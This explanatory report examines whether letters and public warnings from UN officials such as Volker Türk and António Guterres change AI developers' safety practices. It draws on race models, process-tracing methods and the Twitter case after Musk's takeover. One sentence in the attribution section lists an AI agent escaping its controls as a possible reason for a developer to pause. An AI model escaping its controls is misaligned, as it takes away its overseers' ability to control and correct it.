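# Do letters and public warnings from international officials change AI developers' safety practices?

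## Who writes to AI developers, and what power they have

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to states and leading AI companies on 14 September 2026. He has no power to fine or inspect the companies. Speaking in Geneva two months later, he said he had urged them to introduce effective safeguards "before it is too late", and complained that the world still had "no common rules to pace or steer AI development", according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*.

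He wrote to frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A safety practice is anything a developer does to reduce risk, such as testing before release whether a model will help a user break into computer systems. Several developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets in advance which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

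Letters, speeches, reports and voluntary pledges are soft governance tools, which means they can influence conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. A binding rule is a legal duty, and a regulator or court can punish anyone who breaches it. Everything the UN sends to an AI company is soft in this sense, whoever signs it, but the signatories differ considerably in their standing and in whom they can ask for help.

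### The senders

The best known of these officials is the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The UN Charter makes him the organisation's chief administrative officer and lets him bring threats to international peace before the Security Council, but it gives him no authority over private firms. He mostly uses his position to speak publicly. In July 2026 he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in which every country has a seat. In a speech that the UN published, he told delegates that an experiment was under way on their societies "without a plan and without consent". A panel of forty scientists and other specialists supplies the delegates with evidence, but neither group can order a company to do anything. Delegates will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

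Türk's post has a narrower mandate, set out in a UN General Assembly resolution of December 1993, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), which lists eleven responsibilities. The High Commissioner is to hold "a dialogue with all Governments", give advice and technical help to states that request it, make recommendations to UN bodies, coordinate the UN's human rights work and report once a year. He works under the Secretary-General's authority and must respect the domestic jurisdiction of states. The resolution does not mention companies. The closest basis for writing to one is the first and vaguest responsibility, to promote and protect everyone's enjoyment of all human rights. That is enough to justify a letter, but it gives him no right to demand documents, enter a data centre or punish a company for not replying.

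Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that Türk won a second four-year term in July 2026 despite opposition from Russia and the United States. American opposition is a problem for him because many leading developers are American, and the High Commissioner ordinarily reaches a company through its government. But the Assembly allows only one renewal, so he no longer needs either government's goodwill to be reappointed.

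The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints independent experts. Some work alone as special rapporteurs on a single right or country, and others sit in small working groups. They are not UN staff and receive no UN salary, which gives them some freedom to be blunt but very little administrative capacity. *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (Dolgoff, 2026) describes a report on AI and expression that Irene Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, presented to the Council on 17 June 2026. A year earlier, the Working Group on Business and Human Rights called on states and businesses to bring their purchase and use of AI into line with UN standards, in a statement carried by ReliefWeb (*Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*). These experts can also send a company a communication, a formal letter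 that sets out allegations and asks for a reply, though the company has no legal duty to answer.

UN agencies such as UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture, work mainly through their member states. UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, but it does not legally bind them. If an agency's members negotiate a treaty, it binds the states that ratify it, but it affects developers only after one of those states passes a law.

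As a group, national regulators have no more power than Türk has, but each member has legal powers in its own country. If data protection authorities from a dozen countries sign a letter to an AI company, the letter carries no penalty. Each signatory, however, can open an investigation under its own statute, demand records and, in many countries, impose a fine, at least where the company does business within its reach. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to treat such a letter as advance notice that investigations may follow.

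### Why human rights treaties stop short of companies

A state that ratifies a human rights treaty undertakes to respect people's rights, protect them from abuse by others and take positive steps to fulfil them. The duty to protect applies to companies indirectly, by requiring the state to pass and enforce laws that restrain them. The UN rights office gives the minimum working age as an example in *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), and writes that the treaties "generally do not impose direct legal obligations on private actors". There are exceptions elsewhere in international law, notably in the law of armed conflict. But if an AI company harms people's rights and no domestic law forbids it, the state that failed to act will usually be the party in breach of a human rights treaty.

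This left a gap, and in 2005 the UN asked John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, to clarify what companies owe. After six years and 47 consultations and expert meetings, he produced the 31 *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under the Principles, states have a *duty* to protect people from abuse by businesses, and companies have a *responsibility* to respect rights, which means avoiding harm to them and dealing with any harm that occurs, whether or not the state does its part. Victims must have access to a remedy. Ruggie chose the words "duty" and "responsibility" with care, and he added a statement that the Principles create no new obligations in international law.

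The rights office says the Principles are not merely voluntary. Many states have written parts of them into domestic law, and companies write them into contracts with clients and suppliers, which a court can usually enforce. A company that ignores them also faces what the office calls the "court of public opinion", made up of employees, consumers, communities and investors. That is fair, but legislatures and contracting parties create the legal obligations, and public opinion is not a legal sanction. A developer can therefore face consequences for ignoring the Principles even though no UN body can impose them. A 2023 Human Rights Council resolution likewise described states as "the primary duty-bearers" and only encouraged technology companies to apply the Principles.

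Türk argues that the legal position is changing. In November 2025 he pointed to recent court rulings in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that companies can be held accountable for human rights abuses (UN News, 2025). He also supports negotiations on a legally binding international instrument, according to UN Bahrain. The rulings concerned companies' operations, supply chains and environmental practices, which are quite different from training an AI model, and the instrument is not yet binding because it is still being negotiated.

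### Human rights due diligence

Under the Principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps. The company uses it to find, prevent and account for harm it may cause to people's rights.

1. The company assesses the actual and possible effects of its activities on people's rights.
2. It acts on the findings, which may mean altering a product or abandoning a plan.
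3. It tracks whether the action worked.
4. It communicates how it has dealt with the harm.

The company then repeats the process, because products and their users change. If it finds that it has caused or contributed to harm, it must also provide a remedy or help provide one. The rights office sums this up by saying that a company should "know and show" that it respects rights.

If a developer were about to release an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, its staff would ask who might lose money or access to a service if the agent failed or a criminal took control of it. They would ask engineers and some of the people who might be affected. They might then block the agent from payment systems, record its failures after release and publish the results.

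A safety framework overlaps with due diligence, but it applies when a model has a particular capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. Due diligence starts from the people who might suffer, so it also covers harm from models without frontier capabilities, such as a system that wrongly refuses people welfare payments. However, the Principles set no level of capability at which a developer must stop training or hold back a release. A company could therefore follow its own framework faithfully and fall short on due diligence, or run a respectable due diligence process and have no plan for a dangerous model. This makes it important to know which of the two an official means when asking for "safeguards".

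Besides writing letters, the rights office has helped start a voluntary programme on building due diligence into the design of AI products. B-Tech, the office's project on technology companies, started it in July 2026 with BSR, an organisation that advises businesses on sustainability, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

### What the UN wants states to require

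The office set out its current position on government duties in a report published on 18 June 2026 for the Human Rights Council. The report covers states' obligations across the whole life of an AI system, a subject that had received "comparatively limited attention", according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). The office starts from the position that governments cannot leave AI governance to companies. It says governments must regulate private actors all along the chain, including developers, data brokers, infrastructure suppliers and the firms that put systems into use.

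CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* recommends that states require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use. It also calls for supervisory authorities in higher-risk settings to have powers to investigate and enforce, including by making a company submit to an independent audit. Where nobody can effectively reduce a risk, it recommends that the state not deploy the system, or prohibit the use. The Padova centre also recommends that states remove legal barriers to justice such as excessive claims of trade secrecy, a change that would matter to developers in court.

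If a government with frontier developers on its territory did all this, it would have most of the powers that Türk lacks. However, these measures fit frontier safety only loosely. The office singles out law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare and military applications as high-risk areas. These are uses of AI, mostly by governments, and they don't include training a very capable model. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* notes, though, that the office wants due diligence from design and training data onwards.

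Governments could act on part of the June report without passing a law, because they buy AI systems. Under Ruggie's Principles, states should already promote respect for human rights among the firms they buy from, including through contract terms. The June report identifies procurement as a weak spot because AI often enters public administration through private contracts, and procurement rules may contain no binding human rights standards. A developer that wants government business would have to take a human rights clause in a contract more seriously than a letter from an international official.

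In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, asked the UN process to address what leverage exists when major AI companies refuse to take part or comply. It warned that a system with no answer "will lack credibility".

### From public warning to law

The tools for pressuring a developer range roughly from those a company can ignore without consequence to those a court can enforce.

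| Tool | What it is | What can follow if the company does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | A speech or statement about a risk, made to an audience | Nothing, since nobody has asked a particular company to act |
| Open letter | A letter to named recipients that the sender also releases to the public | Outsiders can see who received the request and ask what they did |
| Private letter | A letter to the company alone, often about a specific allegation | The sender can go public, or take the matter to a government |
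| Published list | An official register of companies that meet a stated criterion, such as involvement in an abuse | The name stays on the list, where investors and customers can find it |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by the company itself | Critics can hold the company to its own words |
| Warning from a body with legal power | A notice from a regulator or prosecutor | An investigation, a fine or a ban |
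| Law | A binding rule | A penalty that a regulator or court imposes |

Türk's speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 belongs in the top row. He called for international "red lines", limits on what AI should ever be allowed to do, and asked "where is the action?" (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). His letter a week later belongs in the second row.

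The order is not strict. A private letter can be weaker than an open one because outsiders don't notice if the company fails to reply, but it can also be more exact about what went wrong and less embarrassing to accept. A voluntary commitment ranks fairly high because the company chose the words, but a vague promise is easy to make and to break. A regulator's warning is still a soft tool, and its force comes from the case the regulator could bring next.

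Even the powers in the bottom row depend on somebody using them. The commentary to the United Nations Guiding Principles describes the failure to enforce existing laws on business and human rights as "often a significant legal gap". A statute that no authority enforces may worry a developer less than a letter from a regulator with a record of bringing cases.

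## How a letter could change a developer's decision, and how to tell whether it did

If a developer acts on a letter from a UN official, the likely reasons are that its managers may have learned something, accepted a norm, feared criticism, become more confident that rivals would act too, or come to expect a law. Scholars of international relations have long asked similar questions about soft law, the non-binding rules and promises between governments. Most of their work is about states, which cannot go bankrupt or lose customers to a competitor, so it applies only partly to companies.

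### Five routes from a letter to a change in practice

The simplest way for a letter to change a developer's decision is to give the developer information it lacks. Suppose UN staff in a refugee camp notice that a chatbot is sending people to the wrong place for food, in a language the developer rarely tests. A letter with the dates and the wrong answers would let an engineer reproduce the fault and fix it within days, as long as it reached somebody who could act on it. Developers usually know more than UN officials about frontier risks, because their own staff have tested the models and the officials have not, so they learn little from a general warning that AI may endanger humanity.

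Persuasion changes managers' minds about what they ought to do, even though they may already know the facts. They might accept, for instance, that a company should consult the people an agent could harm before releasing it, and keep consulting them when nobody outside is watching. For this to happen, the managers must respect the sender or at least the argument, and they need authority over budgets and release dates. *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* (Goodman and Jinks, 2013) discusses how one mechanism of influence can weaken another ("crowd out") or strengthen it ("crowd in"). If a company's staff wanted more testing because they thought it right, a public threat might lead the company to hand the matter to its lawyers, who would do the minimum. But the same threat might also get managers to listen to a neglected safety team.

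A company that rejects the argument may still worry about its reputation, because customers can leave, employees can resign and investors can sell. But they first have to notice the refusal, care about it, and be able to tell a company that complied from one that only claimed to. Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that third parties may be unable to observe what a state did, and that without a disinterested adjudicator the injured side cannot credibly show who was at fault. A developer's internal testing is also hard to observe, so reputation would matter more if people who do not answer to the developer checked it.

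Coordination matters when a company would like to be more careful but fears losing ground. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a trap in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. If an official writes openly to all of them on the same day, each knows what the others have received. A date or testing standard in the letter can then become a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Guzman and Meyer give the example of the Olympic Games. Once the International Olympic Committee, a non-governmental body, picks a host city, the losing bidders do not stage competing games because they would gain nothing by it.

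AI developers might gain a great deal by breaking ranks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two developers, each of which is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 121.6, provided no disaster wipes out its gains, and the safe one earns 5.4. Two unsafe developers earn 68 each, again provided they escape disaster. The result depends on how likely the disaster is:

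- Below a probability of about 0.515, the prize for breaking ranks is too large, and the only stable outcome is that both are unsafe.
- Between about 0.515 and 0.921, both being safe and both being unsafe are stable, because each developer does best by matching the other.
- Above about 0.921, only safety is stable.

In the middle range of risk, a letter could help without changing anyone's payoffs, by giving each developer a reason to expect the other to be cautious. But that range starts at a very high level, so with these payoffs a company that put the chance of disaster at one in ten would keep racing whatever the official wrote.

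The timing of an appeal matters as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate. Under the paper's "pacing profile", a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far above the threshold, in which case both race. An official who asks every developer to pause therefore asks more of the firms that are behind than this profile does, and may be asking too late if capabilities are already far above the threshold. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh's work on two such firms also shows that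 pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, and a letter does not reveal what a rival has built.

Finally, a letter may lead a company to prepare for a future law. Legislators can cite the letter, and a company that expects a legal duty in two years may prefer to build the necessary tests now. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues optimistically that soft law can help in the transition to treaties by building shared norms and momentum. Guzman and Meyer describe how an international tribunal or organisation can issue a non-binding interpretation of a binding rule and so change what states expect the rule to require. A High Commissioner could try this by spelling out what a state's existing duty to protect people means for AI, though one official's letter would carry less weight than a tribunal's decision.

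This route depends on a government with authority over the company taking up the request, which it may not do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one binding instrument among the international AI instruments it reviews. National rules are often weak too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 101 governance instruments, of which only six are regulations or similar rules made under a statute. The same study treats a "should" as enforceable soft law only if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, so Türk's recommendations would not qualify.

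Soft law can also hinder binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two often work against each other, though the literature mostly treats them as alternatives or complements. A company might answer a letter with a generous promise, hoping that legislators will lose interest. If that worked, the letter would have produced a response but made a law less likely.

A letter is more likely to work through most of these routes if its request is precise. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise and legally binding, with authority delegated to a third party. A UN official can supply only the precision. If the official asks companies to test each new model for its ability to break into computer systems, and to publish the results before release, a journalist or rival can see which companies have done so. Almost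 any company could say it already complies with a request for "effective safeguards."

### A rule for the company's decision

A simple rule brings most of this together. The company complies if:

R + pS + V > C

R is the reputational loss the developer avoids by complying. S is the size of a legal sanction and p is the probability of receiving it if the developer refuses, so pS is the expected penalty. V is the value of the information in the letter, and C is the cost of complying.

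As an invented example, let C = 100, R = 20, S = 400 and V = 10, say in millions of dollars. If the company puts the probability of a sanction at 0.05, the expected penalty is 20 and the left side comes to 50, so the company ignores the letter. At a probability of 0.3, the expected penalty is 120 and the left side comes to 150, so the company complies. The break-even probability is 0.175.

A letter is most likely to change the decision of a company near the break-even point. Suppose it raises the probability of a sanction by 0.05. If the company started at 0.15, the total rises from 90 to 110 and the company changes its decision. If it started at 0.05, the total rises from 50 to 70 and the decision stays the same. A company that started at 0.3 would have complied without the letter, so an official who took credit for its compliance would be mistaken.

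Coordination lowers C. If 60 of the 100 represents sales the company would lose to less careful rivals, and those rivals agree to the same restraint, the cost falls to 40. A total of 50 is then enough, even though the probability of a sanction is still only 0.05. Persuasion has no term of its own. One can count it as a reduction in C, because managers who have come to care about a harm no longer see the whole expense of preventing it as a loss, but this is only an approximation. The numbers may also differ within a company, since its safety staff and sales staff may read the same letter and put very different values on R.

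A worse problem is that outsiders can make the rule fit any past decision, because they can't see R or V. If a company complies, they can say that its reputation must have been at stake, and if it refuses, that R must have been small. The fit is therefore no evidence that reputation mattered. An analyst should estimate the terms before the company decides, or at least look for evidence of them other than the decision itself.

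### Are letters cheap talk?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not bind anyone. The argument that letters to AI developers are cheap talk runs as follows:

1. No sanction follows if a company ignores the letter.
2. Compliance is costly for a company that has competitors.
3. So nothing changes.

The first premise is true of the sender's own powers, but others can impose consequences. Guzman and Meyer reduce the consequences of breaking an international promise to reputation, retaliation and reciprocity, none of which requires a court. If a developer abandons a shared safety commitment, for example, its rivals may reciprocate by abandoning it too. Guzman and Meyer accept, however, that soft law affects behaviour less than hard law, other things being equal, and that even a total loss of reputation may not deter a violation. They also doubt that reciprocity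 works well among many parties, because each would rather leave enforcement to the others.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a strong version of the second premise, treating acceleration as a company's better choice whatever its rivals do, because a company that accelerates may capture the market if rivals hold back, and one that holds back becomes obsolete if they accelerate. This argument gives too little weight to danger. A company also suffers from a disaster it helps cause, and in the race calculation above, accelerating stops being the better response to a careful rival once the risk is high enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, racing continues indefinitely when risk is low but cannot when risk is high. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought industry could cool the race with "very easy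 things" and a little coordination.

A letter's effect also depends a lot on what the official asks for. A developer that delays a flagship model for three months could lose its lead. Publishing test results that already exist takes a little staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. The sceptic's second premise is therefore plausible for the delay but weak for the publication.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Compliance can be costly for a company and still bring it a larger gain, for example if the letter reveals a fault that was about to lose it a large customer. And when companies could settle into either of two stable outcomes, a message that costs nothing to send can move them all from the worse one to the better one. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the letter changes nothing the company weighs in its decision. That is a reasonable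 guess when a vague appeal goes to a company that thinks disaster unlikely and faces no prospect of regulation, but a poor one when a precise request goes to companies that already want to slow down together.

### Five levels of response

People who say that a letter "worked" may mean quite different things by it. A company's response can reach any of five levels.

| Level | What happens | How it can stop there |
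|---|---|---|
| Reply | The company answers the letter | The answer commits it to nothing |
| Promise | It says publicly what it will do | Nobody turns the promise into a procedure |
| Published policy | It sets out who will do what, and when | Staff skip a step under deadline, or managers amend the document |
| Changed practice | Staff test, secure, monitor or delay a model differently | The new practice misses the cause of the harm |
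| Fewer harms | Fewer people suffer, or suffer less | Not applicable |

Moving from a reply to a promise, and from a promise to a change in testing, takes a further decision each time, often by different people, so evidence of one step does not establish the next. A public affairs office can write a reply in an afternoon. A promise may need the chief executive's approval, and a change in testing needs engineers, computing time and somebody willing to delay a release.

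A company can also keep a promise without changing its current practice if the wording allows it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight commitments that 15 companies made in 2023. The July version applied to generative models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a signatory could keep its word and change nothing about the models it was already selling. Broad agreement between companies doesn't show that their practices have changed either. Two days after Türk wrote, Daily Sabah ran an Associated Press report under the headline *AI rivals agree on need to slow but turning it into practice is harder* (2026).

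A reduction in harm is the hardest change to show, because serious accidents are rare and a year without one may be luck. Better monitoring can also make misuse appear to rise, since a company that starts looking for it will find more. A company may also skip the early levels. It could quietly add the tests without answering the letter, perhaps because its lawyers did not want a written reply on file, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that nothing changed.

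### Tests of attribution

Attribution means showing that a change happened because of a given cause and would not have happened without it. In an article on process tracing, James Mahoney writes that an analyst has to establish that the first event took place, that the later outcome occurred, and that the first caused the second. With an open letter and an announced pause, the first two are often easy to establish. Analysts use process tracing to investigate the third, by examining the steps between a suspected cause and its result within a single case.

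Suppose a developer pauses a training run a week after an official's letter. Before hearing of the pause, an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that the letter had mattered to the company. The analyst also thinks the company had a 60% chance of pausing if the letter mattered and, because it had other reasons to stop, a 50% chance if the letter did not. These numbers are invented too.

In 1,000 such cases, the letter would matter in 200, and 120 of those companies would pause. It would not matter in the other 800, and 400 of those companies would also pause. The letter would have mattered in 120 of the 520 pauses, so seeing a pause raises the analyst's estimate that the letter mattered from 20% to only about 23%. The pause is weak evidence, however striking the dates appear, because companies were nearly as likely to pause when the letter did not matter.

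The figure also overstates the letter's effect if "mattered" means only that managers gave the letter some weight. If those 200 companies would otherwise have paused at the same rate as the rest, 100 of them would have paused anyway. The letter would then have caused only 20 of the 520 pauses, or about 4%.

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives guidelines and caveats for reasoning with explicit probabilities in this way. The main difficulty is that an analyst rarely has good grounds for choosing a probability of 0.6 over 0.7. But writing the numbers down makes the analyst consider how likely the same evidence would be if the letter had done nothing, which is easy to forget.

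Timing is more useful for ruling a letter out. Process tracers call this a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to stay in contention but which does not prove it. If managers decided on a pause before they knew of the letter, the letter did not cause their decision. For example, Türk's letter was dated 14 September 2026, but Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown on 12 September, so the letter cannot explain his call. The relevant date is when the company first heard what was coming, which may be earlier than the date on the letter if officials sent a draft or spoke to staff beforehand.

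A company's stated reasons for a change are evidence, but it may choose them for appearances. It may credit the UN to sound responsible, or leave the UN out to avoid seeming easy to pressure. An explanation that embarrasses the speaker is more credible. If an executive admitted that the company had no plan for a particular danger until the letter arrived, that would be stronger evidence that the letter mattered than a press release praising the High Commissioner.

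The analyst should also list other possible causes and test each as strictly as the letter's influence. A developer might pause because an agent escaped its controls, a regulator opened an inquiry, a competitor delayed its own model, or computing power ran short. These causes should leave different evidence. After an accident, the company would probably stop the systems involved and restart them once engineers had fixed the fault. If a letter was the cause, the new practice should resemble what the official requested, including any details that nobody else was asking for, so a precise letter makes it easier to identify the cause as well as to comply.

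Comparing recipients with similar companies that did not receive the letter can help show whether it had an effect. If four out of ten recipients strengthened their testing and so did four out of ten of the other companies, the letter probably had little effect. But there are few frontier developers to compare, and an official will normally write to the most prominent, who were already under the most pressure to act. If the letter is open, the other companies can read it too and may change their practices in case they are next, which would make the letter seem less effective than it was.

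Internal documents usually provide the best evidence. A dated memo in which managers cite the letter as their reason for delaying a model strongly supports the explanation that the letter mattered, while failing to find one is much weaker evidence against it. In the invented example, suppose such a memo would exist in 30% of the pauses where the letter mattered and in 1% of the others. Among the 520 pauses, that gives 36 memos from the first group and 4 from the second. An analyst who finds a memo can therefore raise the estimated probability that the letter mattered from 23% to 90%. An analyst who could be sure that no memo existed would lower it only to 17.5%.

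Outsiders seldom see these papers unless a court, a legislative inquiry or a leak makes them public. The papers that become public may be a biased selection, because lawyers ask for documents that help their case and employees leak ones that anger them. Minutes can also mislead if an executive who had already decided on a delay cited the UN to persuade a reluctant colleague.

Often an analyst can defend no more than a contribution claim, meaning that the letter was one of several causes that together produced the change. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, developed a method for testing such claims with explicit criteria for how strongly the data support them. The claim has to be specific enough for evidence to contradict it. For example, the minutes of a board meeting could contradict the claim that the letter brought the company's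 decision forward by at least a month, whereas almost any evidence is compatible with the claim that the letter played a part.

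## Public appeals by UN officials to technology companies, 2022 to mid-2026

On 5 November 2022, less than three weeks after becoming High Commissioner, Türk sent an open letter to Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter (which he later renamed X) for $44 billion. Musk had reportedly dismissed the company's whole human rights team and all but two members of its ethical AI team. The letter is the closest precedent for Türk's September 2026 letter to AI developers, because he sent both and had no more legal power over Twitter than over the developers. Four years on, it is also possible to see what Twitter did next.

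### What Türk asked of Twitter

Türk urged Musk to "ensure human rights are central to the management of Twitter", according to Scoop's *UN Human Rights Chief Türk Issues Open Letter To Twitter’s Elon Musk*, and set out six requests:

1. Stand up for privacy and free expression as far as the law allows, and report openly on government requests that would infringe them.
2. Avoid amplifying content that harms other people's rights, such as disinformation about vaccines.
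3. Keep the rules against hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, and remove such content promptly.
4. Keep Twitter's data open to researchers through its APIs, the interfaces that let outside software retrieve posts.
5. Refrain from invasive tracking of users, and resist unjustified government requests for their data.
6. Keep the platform safe in every language, with staff who understand the local context.

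He said the dismissals were not "an encouraging start", but none of the six points asked Musk to rehire anybody.

There is little sign that Musk did. The best staffing figures are available because Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal power to demand them from the company in June 2023. In the regulator's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), X reported that it had 279 engineers working on trust and safety the day before the takeover and 55 at the end of May 2023. Public policy staff fell by almost 80% and directly employed moderators by more than half, according to the regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Some of these cuts came before the letter, so the number of people Musk dismissed after receiving it is unclear, but he had not restored the safety workforce almost seven months later.

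Musk also closed Twitter's main channel for outside advice. The Trust and Safety Council, which the company formed in 2016, brought together around 100 independent civil rights, human rights and other organisations. Ortutay (2022) reported for the Associated Press that Twitter dissolved it by email on 12 December 2022, the night its members were due to meet the company. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a member, called the council a longstanding way to reduce harm to users and wrote that Twitter promised "bilateral or small group meetings" in its place (CPJ, 2022). Türk had not mentioned the council, but a company that wanted human rights at the centre of its management would be very unlikely to begin by dismissing its advisers.

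The request about research access had the clearest outcome. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free use of its APIs, and it later charged prices that most academics could not pay. Its reporting on government requests also lapsed. JURIST's *Twitter must maintain ‘basic human right to freely impart and receive information’* (January 2023) noted that the company had last updated its transparency report blog in July 2022. X did not publish another full global transparency report until September 2024.

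Türk's first request was tested in May 2023, when Twitter limited access to some tweets in Turkey. Musk said Turkey would otherwise have throttled the whole service. He promised to share what the Turkish government had sent him, but had not yet done so when Brussels Signal (2023) covered the dispute. It is difficult to say whether he broke with Türk's letter, because it asked for resistance only "to the fullest extent possible, under relevant laws", and a company can nearly always argue that it went as far as it could.

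The record on hate speech is mixed. Twitter still had a written policy against hateful conduct in April 2023, as Türk had asked. It had no staff working only on hateful conduct, but it told the Australian regulator that it had none before the takeover either. Türk's requests on tracking and languages are harder to judge because he gave no baseline, such as a number of moderators for each language.

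X now assesses its effects on people's rights. In its account of its method, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), X cites the UN Guiding Principles as one of its models. But X carries out this assessment under Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to examine the risks they create. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, before Türk wrote, so the legal duty would have existed without his letter.

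X also fell in an independent index of how well large technology companies protect users' rights, from first place, which it had long held, to seventh in the 2025 edition (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2025). Ranking Digital Rights (2025), which compiles the index, found that X had stopped disclosing any oversight of how its practices affect free expression and privacy, and placed it behind every other company on human rights due diligence. The 2025 edition covers policies in force on 1 August 2024, and the previous edition predates Musk's takeover, so comparing them shows a decline under Musk but not when each change happened.

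Musk does not seem to have replied, and there is no evidence that the letter influenced the company. In December 2022, The Hill's *UN human rights chief calls on Musk to respect free speech* referred to the letter without mentioning a reply. The letter did give others, including campaigners, something to quote. UN experts cited it in January 2023 when they appealed to social media companies over racial hatred, UN News reported. The same month, two press freedom groups, CPJ and RSF (2023), wrote to Twitter asking it to base its policies on the Guiding Principles.

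The Twitter case alone proves little about AI developers. Musk controlled the company, had bought it partly to loosen its rules on speech, and was cutting costs quickly. A developer whose managers already share Türk's concerns would be more likely to act on an appeal.

### The suspended journalists

A dispute the following month at first looks like better evidence of UN influence. On Wednesday 14 December 2022, Twitter suspended an account that tracked Musk's private jet, and it soon banned sharing live location information. On Thursday evening it suspended several journalists, including reporters from the New York Times, CNN and the Washington Post. By Saturday, Twitter had reinstated most of them, and Türk had publicly criticised its conduct.

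Musk polled Twitter's users and lifted the journalists' suspensions before Türk commented, so Türk's comment could not have caused the reinstatements. Türk wrote that it was "good news" that journalists were being reinstated, but that he still had serious concerns.

Other UN officials had spoken before Musk restored the journalists' accounts. On Friday Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, tweeted that she was "deeply disturbed", according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk restores Twitter accounts of journalists* (2022), and Guterres's spokesman called the suspensions a dangerous precedent. But officials from France, Germany, Britain and the EU also condemned them, and the EU warned that Twitter could face fines, The Journal reported. Advertisers were leaving, and shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, fell 4.7% on Friday. Musk would have faced nearly all of this pressure without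 the UN's statements.

Musk credited the poll, writing that "the people have spoken". Users could vote to lift the suspensions immediately or in seven days, and 58.7% chose immediately, according to Fortune (2022). Musk had therefore already offered to back down within a week, and the vote could affect only the date. He may have preferred to say that he was obeying his users rather than a European commissioner.

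Türk also asked Musk to commit to decisions based on published policies that respect rights. The next day Twitter announced a new ban on links to other social networks. At least one journalist was still suspended that Sunday, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk reinstates suspended journalists on Twitter after backlash* (2022), and a CNN reporter said he could not tweet until he removed a post. The episode suggests that many critics together, some with legal power, can get a company to reverse a single visible decision quickly, but nobody here achieved the larger request of changing how the company makes such decisions.

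### Guterres's requests to AI companies

Guterres has warned about AI since 2017, mostly in general terms. In mid-2026 he began to ask companies for particular things.

On 23 June, at London Climate Action Week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. He called on "every major AI company" to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, and to commit to powering every data centre with renewable energy by 2030 (United Nations, *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*). The idea came from a report on AI's environmental costs by UN University, the UN's academic arm. Kaveh Madani, who led that work, presented disclosure as a "golden chance" for the industry to correct wrong perceptions, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). He was appealing to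 companies' interest in their reputation, without threatening them.

Several companies had made similar energy pledges years earlier. Google said in 2020 that it would run on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030. Microsoft promised the same year to cover all its consumption with renewable purchases by 2025, and Amazon said its renewable purchases matched all its electricity use in 2023. None of these is quite what Guterres requested, because a company can match its yearly consumption with renewable purchases while one of its data centres runs on gas at night, and Google's target allows nuclear power, which is carbon-free but not renewable.

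In 2025 the French developer Mistral published the carbon and water footprint of one of its models, and Google published the energy, water and carbon footprint of a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Guterres acknowledged that a few companies had taken "first steps", but these disclosures came a year before his request, so they cannot be a response to it. No major developer seems to have accepted the initiative in full since June. Guterres gave no date for the disclosures, so companies that have published nothing have not missed a deadline.

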